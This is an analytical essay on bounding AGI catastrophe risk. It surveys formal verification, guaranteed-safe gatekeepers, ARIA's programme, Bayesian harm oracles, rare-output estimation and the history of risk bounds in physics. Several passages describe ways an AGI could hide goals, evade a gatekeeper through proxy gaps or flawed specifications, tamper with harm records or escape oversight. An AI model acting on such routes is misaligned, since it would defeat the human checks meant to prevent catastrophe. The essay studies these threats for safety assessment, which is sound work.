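A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test only shows how a system behaved on the inputs that testers tried. A proof also holds whether or not the system can recognise a test. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a toy example in which a neural network learned to add numbers and an automated tool turned its method into a Python program. His team then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to run the program in place of the network.

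Whether an AGI's output will kill a billion people depends on what the output leads to in the world, so a proof that bounds the probability of catastrophe needs a mathematical description of the relevant parts of the world as well as of the system. For the sample claim set out earlier, the proof would have to cover everything the system does for two years, any successor it builds, and the consequences for twenty years.

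### One action through a guaranteed-safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which outsiders can audit, that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check an action without knowing why the AI chose it, which is a large advantage when the AI might be hiding its goals.

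Suppose an AGI orders a laboratory to make a new stretch of DNA and insert it into bacteria. A gatekeeper, a verifier placed between the AGI and the laboratory's machines, holds the order until the check is complete. The world model describes how the altered bacteria might grow and escape the building, but it does not predict what the staff will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to hold for every one.

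Suppose the specification requires that the order have a probability of at most $10^{-10}$ of causing more than a billion deaths within twenty years. The verifier derives from the world model that the DNA has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of producing an organism that could spread and kill on that scale, and that such an organism would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the sealed room alive, whatever the staff did. The product is $10^{-11}$, so the gatekeeper releases the order. If an unlocked door would let a technician carry a sample out, the verifier has to assume that someone does. The second factor then becomes 1, the product rises to $10^{-5}$, and the gatekeeper refuses the order.

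If the world model is right, holding every action to the $10^{-10}$ limit keeps the total risk from a billion actions at or below 10%, like the earlier allowance for ordinary slips.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for world models runs from no model, through black-box simulators trained on data, to causal models that human experts have fully audited and models derived from the laws of physics. Their scale for verifiers has eleven levels. Ordinary testing and automated red-teaming fall in the lower half, and only the top three levels count as strong. At the lowest of these three, the verifier measures how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet checked. The next level requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and the highest requires a proof short enough for a person to read.

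### Errors in the proof and gaps in the description

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave two reasons why a proof does not reduce the probability of failure to zero. The proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof is about a formal description, which may not match the real system or what people wanted from it.

Mistakes in proofs are much less of a problem now that computers can check a formal proof line by line. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can rely on a checked proof without following it, as long as they trust the checker.

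A mismatch between the description and reality is harder to remove. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

For the DNA order, the largest gap is in biological knowledge. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the knowledge that such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are already known, engineers could build the synthesiser with far less biological knowledge, but it would not stop an AGI from designing a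 new pathogen.

Andrew Dickson generalizes the objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even if they had, collecting accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees would be very difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, replied beneath Dickson's essay that he agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems far more sophisticated mathematically. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to produce, but it would not supply missing measurements of cells.

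Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved from it holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over a billion steps, a 50% bound would again require $\epsilon$ below about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish an error rate that low for a model of biology.

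They also argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, then people can build a sufficiently accurate world model. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier needs a model that covers every way an approved action could go wrong. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AGI, which the assessor does not trust.

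Their most convincing reply is that every argument for safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to build one, but the assumptions still need evidence from outside the proof.

A safe system may have no proof of its safety. Gödel's completeness theorem, to which some defenders of formal methods appeal, guarantees a proof from a set of axioms only for statements that are true in every world satisfying those axioms. If a system is safe in the real world but dangerous in another world that satisfies the same axioms, its safety can't be proved until someone adds an axiom that rules out the other world.

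### Writing "kills a billion people" as a specification

A count of deaths is easier to formalise than "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues call vague because people disagree about borderline cases. Specifying formally that the system caused the deaths is much harder.

Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For a pivotal task, this wording could be disastrous. Suppose that without the deployment, a rival's AGI would have a 60% chance of killing a billion people. A deployment that stopped the rival but had its own 60% chance of killing a billion people would not increase the risk, so it would meet the specification. The specification must limit the deaths that the system itself causes, which requires a formal definition of causation. Dalrymple and colleagues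 cite proposals for one but say that causation is not easy to formalise in general.

As in testing, the verifier would probably have to look for an event that comes before the deaths, such as living material leaving the laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. An AGI that wanted to cause a pandemic could keep all living material inside the laboratory and email the pathogen's genetic sequence to another laboratory.

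The developers could then forbid the system to send out information as well. This specification would be sufficient but not necessary for safety, and fairly easy to write. But an AGI that can affect nothing outside one building cannot carry out a pivotal task. The developers would have to permit some large effects, and each would need its own argument that it could not cause a catastrophe.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

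ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started a programme called Safeguarded AI in mid-2024 to put these ideas into practice. It began under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. According to Ammann, the original plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

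In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine-learning skills that the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general-purpose models to acquire many of those skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the next round of work on physical applications, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient.

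The programme has £59 million in total and will end in 2027. It is paying eight teams £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In its latest call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to state the threats and assumptions behind each proof, and a separate team then attacks the result.

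Some of this work could help with an AGI. A proof that an agent cannot leave its container would rule out some ways a system might gain unauthorised access, but it would not limit what the AGI could do through the channels its operators open for the pivotal task. ARIA's programme no longer plans to demonstrate a gatekeeper for AGI. It changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for international agreement, so the change does not show that such a gatekeeper is impossible.

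### A cautious estimate over plausible theories

A gatekeeper needs a world model, and the assessor may not know which of many models is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes using many models, called theories, at once, and assumes that one of them is correct. Averaging their estimates of the harm from an action can hide a danger that the correct theory predicts but most others don't. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, but a single bad theory could then block every action. The method therefore takes the highest estimate among theories that fit the data well enough.

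Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' theorem updates as data arrive. The method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the set of theories it keeps $K$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

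$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action, true theory}) \le \max_{i \in K} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action, theory } i)$$

for every action at every time.

Suppose three theories remain after some data:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Kept at $\alpha = 0.05$ | Kept at $\alpha = 0.004$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.001% | yes | yes |
| B | 9% | 1% | yes | yes |
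| C | 1% | 60% | no | yes |

The average estimate of harm is about 0.7%. The cautious estimate is 1% when $\alpha$ is 0.05 and 60% when $\alpha$ is 0.004. If the true theory had a prior probability of 10% and the assessor wants the limit to hold with 95% probability, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The guaranteed limit is therefore 60%, although the theory behind it has only a 1% chance of being right.

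This guarantee suits a long deployment because $\delta$ covers the whole deployment, however many actions it includes. If a gatekeeper permits an action only when a cautious estimate of its probability of harm is at most $c$, the total probability of harm over $N$ actions is at most $\delta + Nc$. To keep this bound within 50% over a billion actions with $\delta$ at 5%, $c$ can be at most $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$.

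The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. To choose $\alpha$, the assessor has to know roughly how large that probability is. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm provides an upper limit on the probability of harm, but the result does not establish how much data is enough.

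They tested both versions on a small game. In each of 10,000 episodes, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns and learned about their rewards from the results. A reward above a set threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally likely at first, and the true rule was always among them.

With $\alpha$ close to 0, the gatekeeper prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. It rejected few actions when $\alpha$ was close to 1, but explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of an action that had a 50% chance of causing one. Values in between performed much like a gatekeeper that used the average estimate. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely rules requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The method can therefore prevent harm, but a setting low enough for a strong guarantee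 may leave the agent unable to do much.

With an AGI, this problem would be far worse. The list of theories would be enormous, so the true one might have a prior probability of one in a billion. A 95% guarantee would then require $\alpha$ below $5 \times 10^{-11}$. If a theory agreed with the true one about everything observed so far but predicted a catastrophe from the next large action, the observations would not have changed its probability relative to the true theory's. Unless its prior was extremely low, the method would keep it, and the gatekeeper would refuse the action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the AI, but no mentor can demonstrate a pivotal task that nobody has carried out.

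They also consider a system that might tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, no data can distinguish a theory that predicts actual harm from one that predicts recorded harm. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories, so if the true theory counts tampering as harm, the gatekeeper could refuse the first attempt. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate all these probabilities, and an AGI might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

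### Estimating rare outputs from a network's weights

Gatekeepers check a system's actions from outside. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is studying whether researchers can use a neural network's internal workings to estimate the probability of a rare output without first observing one.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how likely a language model is to choose a particular word fragment next, given random text from a precisely specified distribution. They used models of one, two and four layers and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then selected fragments with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

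One method splits the model's final internal activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every example of one with every example of the other, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose an output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs in one run in 10,000. The real samples would contain about seven of each, probably never together, and the recombined samples would give an estimate of about $10^{-8}$. But if the unusual values tend to occur together, the true probability might be $10^{-6}$, a hundred times higher, and the real samples would probably contain no example to reveal the error.

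On these small models, the recombination method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling over inputs generally beat both. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it fails when they are too hard to find, as the trigger for a hidden disposition may be. ARC therefore remained interested in methods that don't need an example of such an input.

In later work, ARC stopped using input samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks whose inputs follow a bell curve. If the signal reaching a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. The new method approximates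 such averages layer by layer, tracking the means, variances and correlations of the activations, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers with $n$ neurons each, the method can reach a given high accuracy about $n$ times faster than sampling when $n$ is large. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), it outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Developers could in principle train a network to lower such an estimate, which Wu and colleagues see as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

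These experiments used untrained networks with random weights. The theorem covers only certain kinds of neuron, and it bounds the average error across random networks. It therefore provides no upper bound for any particular network, least of all one that has acquired a hidden disposition in training. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, and nobody can write down the distribution of situations an AGI will meet during a two-year task.

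### Proofs written by AI

Neither Tegmark's adding program nor ARC's theorem about random networks bounds the behaviour of a trained language model. AI systems that write formal proofs could make it practical to prove results about larger systems. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically grown steeply with the software's size, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, treats whether such proofs can secure critical software at an industrial scale as an open question.

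People do not have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Dalrymple adds that a checker is harder for an AI to exploit than a set of tests, since a program can pass the tests and still be wrong in cases they don't cover.

AI can also search for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. For a power grid controller, one such certificate is a formula that assigns a number to every state of the grid. The number is lower in every starting state than in any dangerous state, and it never increases while the controller runs, so the grid cannot reach a dangerous state. A neural network can propose the formula. A small trusted program can then check it against the equations that govern the grid, but no comparable equations describe a world that contains an AGI.

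As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. A valid proof can be useless if its specification is badly written. For example, a shutdown system whose alarm can never sound provably meets the requirement "if the alarm sounds, the machine stops." An AGI trying to get a dangerous plan approved might find it easier to suggest a flawed specification than to defeat the proof checker. AI-written proofs therefore greatly improve the prospects for verifying software, but they help much less with bounding the probability of catastrophe, where most of the uncertainty is about the world.

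### A reviewer's list

Tegmark would make it illegal to build an AGI without quantitative safety bounds. Under such a law, developers would have a strong incentive to submit proofs that rest on convenient premises. A reviewer should ask for a list of every premise, its status, and what happens to the bound if it is false. For the DNA order, the list might look like this:

| Premise | Status | If the premise is false |
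|---|---|---|
| The limit follows from the world model | Proved, and checked by computer | The limit has no support |
| The DNA has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a lethal, contagious organism | Assumed, from a model of biology | The limit rises to as much as $10^{-6}$ |
| Such an organism has at most a 1-in-a-million chance of escaping, whatever the staff do | Proved for the software that controls the locks; assumed for the walls and filters | The limit rises to as much as $10^{-5}$ |
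| The hardware runs the gatekeeper as its designers described it | Tested | The gatekeeper may release any order |
| The formula in the specification covers every way the order could cause a billion deaths | Human judgement | An order can meet the specification and still cause a catastrophe |

The reviewer should also ask:

- Is the thing that the developers proved safe the thing that will run? A proof about a simplified copy, or about an earlier set of parameters, does not automatically carry over.
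- Where did each probability in the world model come from? A figure that came from tests or expert opinion is no more reliable for appearing in a proof.
- If the case uses a cautious estimate over many theories, how did the assessor choose $\alpha$, and what prior probability does that choice assume for the true theory?
- Who checked the specification? The checkers should be independent of the developer and of any AI that helped to write it, and they should have tried to describe a catastrophe that it would permit.
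- Which actions does the gatekeeper still allow? If it refuses every action that the pivotal task requires, the developers will be under pressure to loosen it, and the reviewer needs to assess the version that they will actually use.

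## How physicists bounded the risk of one-time experiments

Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, and before two particle colliders started up half a century later, physicists had to decide whether an experiment could destroy the world. They could not learn from a first failure, and they had no smaller failures to extrapolate from. They relied on theory and on similar events in nature, and each time they concluded that the experiment was safe. These cases are the closest precedents for bounding the risk of an AGI deployment.

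### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a small group at Berkeley were studying whether an atomic bomb could work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat the air nearby and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, did a calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with John Horgan (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, 2023).

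Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the Trinity test. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away, and most of this radiation escapes because air is very transparent to it. The three physicists compared the gain with the loss over a range of temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate that almost certainly exaggerated the danger.

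Even so, the energy lost always exceeded the energy gained from fusion. According to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, fusion at 11 billion kelvins would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost, and real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of kelvins. The margin shrinks at higher temperatures, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, puts the lowest ratio of loss to gain at about 1.6. The 1946 team found that ratio uncomfortably low, but no bomb they were considering could have come near the temperature at which it occurs.

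They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). They also called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the analysis from first principles, and it reached essentially the same conclusion.

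### "Three in a million"

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. In the passage Yiu quotes, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

Probably no one calculated such a figure. Kent finds nothing in the 1946 report that resembles a probability or could be used to derive the figure. In 2000, he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible.

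Compton may not have said it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected a statement that made him look reckless. Bethe's account may also have become more certain over time. Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken", and Wellerstein suspects that he later played down how much doubt had remained in 1945.

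An energy balance doesn't produce a probability by itself. It shows that ignition cannot happen if the physics and the inputs are right, but it supports no conclusion about the risk if something is wrong. A reasonable probability for July 1945 would have been the chance of a serious mistake multiplied by the chance of ignition given that mistake. There is no sign that anyone estimated either number.

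### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole or push empty space into a lower-energy state. That change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. Some kinds of strangelet could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until they consumed the Earth.

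In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued mainly from theory. They estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most $10^{-22}$ times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to form a black hole. A strangelet disaster required four things: strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) had to last long enough to be dangerous, collisions had to be able to make them, and they had to carry negative charge so that they would attract nuclei. Experts thought each of these unlikely.

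Theory was less decisive about the decay of empty space, so Jaffe and colleagues turned to cosmic rays, fast particles that have been colliding throughout the history of the universe. About $10^{47}$ comparable collisions have taken place in the region whose effects could have reached us by now, and none has triggered a decay. RHIC would produce about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions in ten years. This limits its total risk to roughly

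$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11}}{10^{47}} = 2 \times 10^{-36}.$$

This is essentially the zero-failure limit, with natural events serving as the tests. For 95% confidence, the figure would be three times as large. As with any test record, the limit applies only if the tests are representative.

The Moon has not turned into strange matter after billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes, but this might not show that strangelets made at RHIC would be harmless. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, any strangelet it creates flies off at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in the next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

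Dar and colleagues therefore counted the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below $10^{-19}$ per collision, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year of running RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that this bound also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before reaching a star but still last long enough to do damage on Earth. They thought this would require far-fetched assumptions, and relied on theory to rule it out.

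In 2008, the physicists Giddings and Mangano used three arguments to address the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that all three would have to fail for a disaster to happen. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they don't evaporate, they would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous at the LHC but harmless when cosmic rays make them, and known physics makes this unlikely. Third, if they are both stable and neutral, any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

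### How small is small enough

Kent's main criticism is that the physicists had no agreed standard for an acceptable bound and judged their bounds acceptable after calculating them. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the annual risk equaled their upper limit of $2 \times 10^{-9}$, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review described bounds of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew this language after Kent objected, but as he understands it, the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

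Kent multiplies a bound by the number of people at risk to show how many expected deaths it permits. The limit from Dar and colleagues is $2 \times 10^{-8}$ over ten years, which allows 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubts that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He calculates that matching British policy on radiation hazards would require a risk far below $10^{-15}$ per year. The true risk may well be zero, but someone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. Kent wants society to agree on risk thresholds before anyone does the calculation, and to involve experts who have no stake in the experiment.

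By the same arithmetic, an AGI deployment that only just met Yudkowsky's 50% bound would have an expected death toll of at least 500 million. He accepts that risk only because of the danger from rival AGIs, whereas RHIC's physicists could have waited safely. A developer who uses the 50% bound therefore also needs evidence that waiting would be worse.

### Observers exist only where nothing went wrong

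Another weakness of the argument from nature is that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had turned into strange matter. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that all observers find that their own planet has survived, whether such disasters are common or rare. The Earth's survival is therefore not good evidence that they are rare.

A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes the size of the effect clear. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain catastrophe occurred in the past, and $Q$ the probability that humans would exist today if it had. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that people who do exist will find that it occurred is

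$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

If $P$ is 50% and $Q$ is 10%, this comes to 9%, so the historical record makes the catastrophe look much rarer than it is. If $Q$ is zero, the record will contain no catastrophes, whatever the value of $P$. An event that killed one billion people out of eight billion would leave many survivors to record it, so the bias is small for Yudkowsky's threshold, but it matters much more for human extinction.

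Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the bias by looking at objects whose destruction would not have affected us, such as the other planets, which all still exist. This doesn't work for the decay of empty space, because the decay would spread at the speed of light and destroy any observer at the moment it became visible. For that case, they use the time when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space were destroyed frequently, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They then assume that natural events trigger them at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, which gives an annual accelerator risk below $10^{-12}$.

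Kent rejects this derivation in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If planets face a constant risk after they form, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the risk. The date would matter only if the catastrophe could also ruin a region before its planets formed. That is implausible for asteroids or strangelets, but it seems right for the decay of empty space, where the argument is most needed. Kent also disputes the factor of a thousand. He says the most conservative assumptions in the Brookhaven review give a factor of only ten, which would weaken the limit to $10^{-10}$.

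### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues note that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in its safety case. They draw a general lesson from it. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and let $A$ mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report estimates $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. The decision depends on $P(X)$, which splits into two cases like the earlier formula for a hidden disposition:

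$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If one argument in a thousand of this quality is flawed, and a flawed argument means a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the second term is one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Improving the calculation hardly helps:

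| Calculated risk | Chance that the argument fails | Risk if it fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-40}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-9}$, from each of two independent arguments | $10^{-6}$ (both fail) | $10^{-3}$ | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The second row is realistic. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC.

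Scientific arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their bound. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, or about a million times the annual risk they calculated. Most such errors would not mean that RHIC is dangerous, but if even a tiny fraction did, the risk from errors would exceed the calculated risk.

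Ord and colleagues divide possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An error of two to four times would not matter where losses exceed gains a thousandfold, as in the atmosphere at 11 billion kelvins, but it could matter a great deal where losses are only 1.6 times gains.

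The most useful remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first, as in the table's last row. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a team of critics try to demonstrate the risk while another assesses it. But real arguments are seldom fully independent. Kent notes that the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC rely on theoretical assumptions, so one mistake in the theory could undermine both those bounds and the theoretical case for safety.

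Some readers object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe can't be perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to cause a catastrophe, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the objection is even weaker for AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

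### Comparing the physics cases with AGI

Physicists could trust nuclear and particle physics to predict what would happen in a new experiment because they had tested it in many others. No comparable theory predicts which goals an AI system will acquire from training, or what it will do once it can seize control.

The physicists also had natural experiments, at least for the colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits do not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, and no AGI has ever occurred in nature. The strangelet dispute shows how closely a natural experiment has to match the planned one. A difference in speed was enough to make the Moon's survival nearly useless as evidence, and weak AI systems differ from an AGI in far more ways. An AGI might also be able to tell a test from real deployment, a problem that doesn't arise with nuclei.

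The last advantage was a large margin. In the ignition case, physicists could calculate the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, exaggerate every danger, and still have a factor of a thousand to spare at temperatures hundreds of times higher than a bomb would reach. Nobody has an equivalent quantity for AGI, and limiting capability is unlikely to provide one for a system strong enough to carry out a pivotal task.

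In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and colleagues nevertheless propose a similar calculation for AI. They define the "Compton constant" as the probability that a powerful AI will escape human control. They study oversight as a contest between a weaker AI that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They suggest that the overseer's failure rate in more realistic contests could serve as an estimate of the Compton constant, and that developers should also consider how often the risk recurs.

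Tegmark and colleagues call the Compton story behind the name apocryphal, and they give his figure as $3 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times the number in Buck's article. A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes developers will supervise an AGI in the way the contests represent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

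Other critics doubt that the nuclear comparison is useful, because AI is software that private companies develop and that spreads through open publication. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* accepts these differences but argues that the physicists' discipline still applies, and concludes that people who warn of AI catastrophe owe the public strong evidence. The 1946 report suggests that developers should instead have to provide evidence of safety. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst wherever they were unsure and tried to show that the atmosphere still would not ignite, without first requiring evidence that it would.

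A Compton constant would also be a value of $P(X \mid A)$, where $A$ includes the assumption that results from contests between weaker systems hold for an AGI. Suppose a developer calculated a constant of 5% for a system whose escape would mean catastrophe, but there was a 30% chance that the calculation did not apply, and a 90% chance of catastrophe in that case. The total probability of catastrophe would be about 30%. This would meet Yudkowsky's 50% bound even with such an unreliable argument, but it would be about six times his 5% bound. To get below 5%, the developer would have to reduce both the calculated risk and the chance that the argument was wrong.

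## Track record of earlier and weaker systems

AI developers lack a theory like the physicists', so they are likely to argue from experience. A company could point out that none of its earlier models caused a catastrophe, or that no model trained with a particular method did, whichever company trained it. It could also release a series of gradually stronger models and argue that each differs only slightly from a predecessor that did no harm. All of these arguments treat the new system as a member of a group with a known history.

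### Counting past successes

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for arguments of this kind. Suppose a development method has produced $n$ products, all of which succeeded, and that each use of the method has the same unknown probability $p$ of success. An observer who knows nothing about $p$ treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the expected chance of another success is

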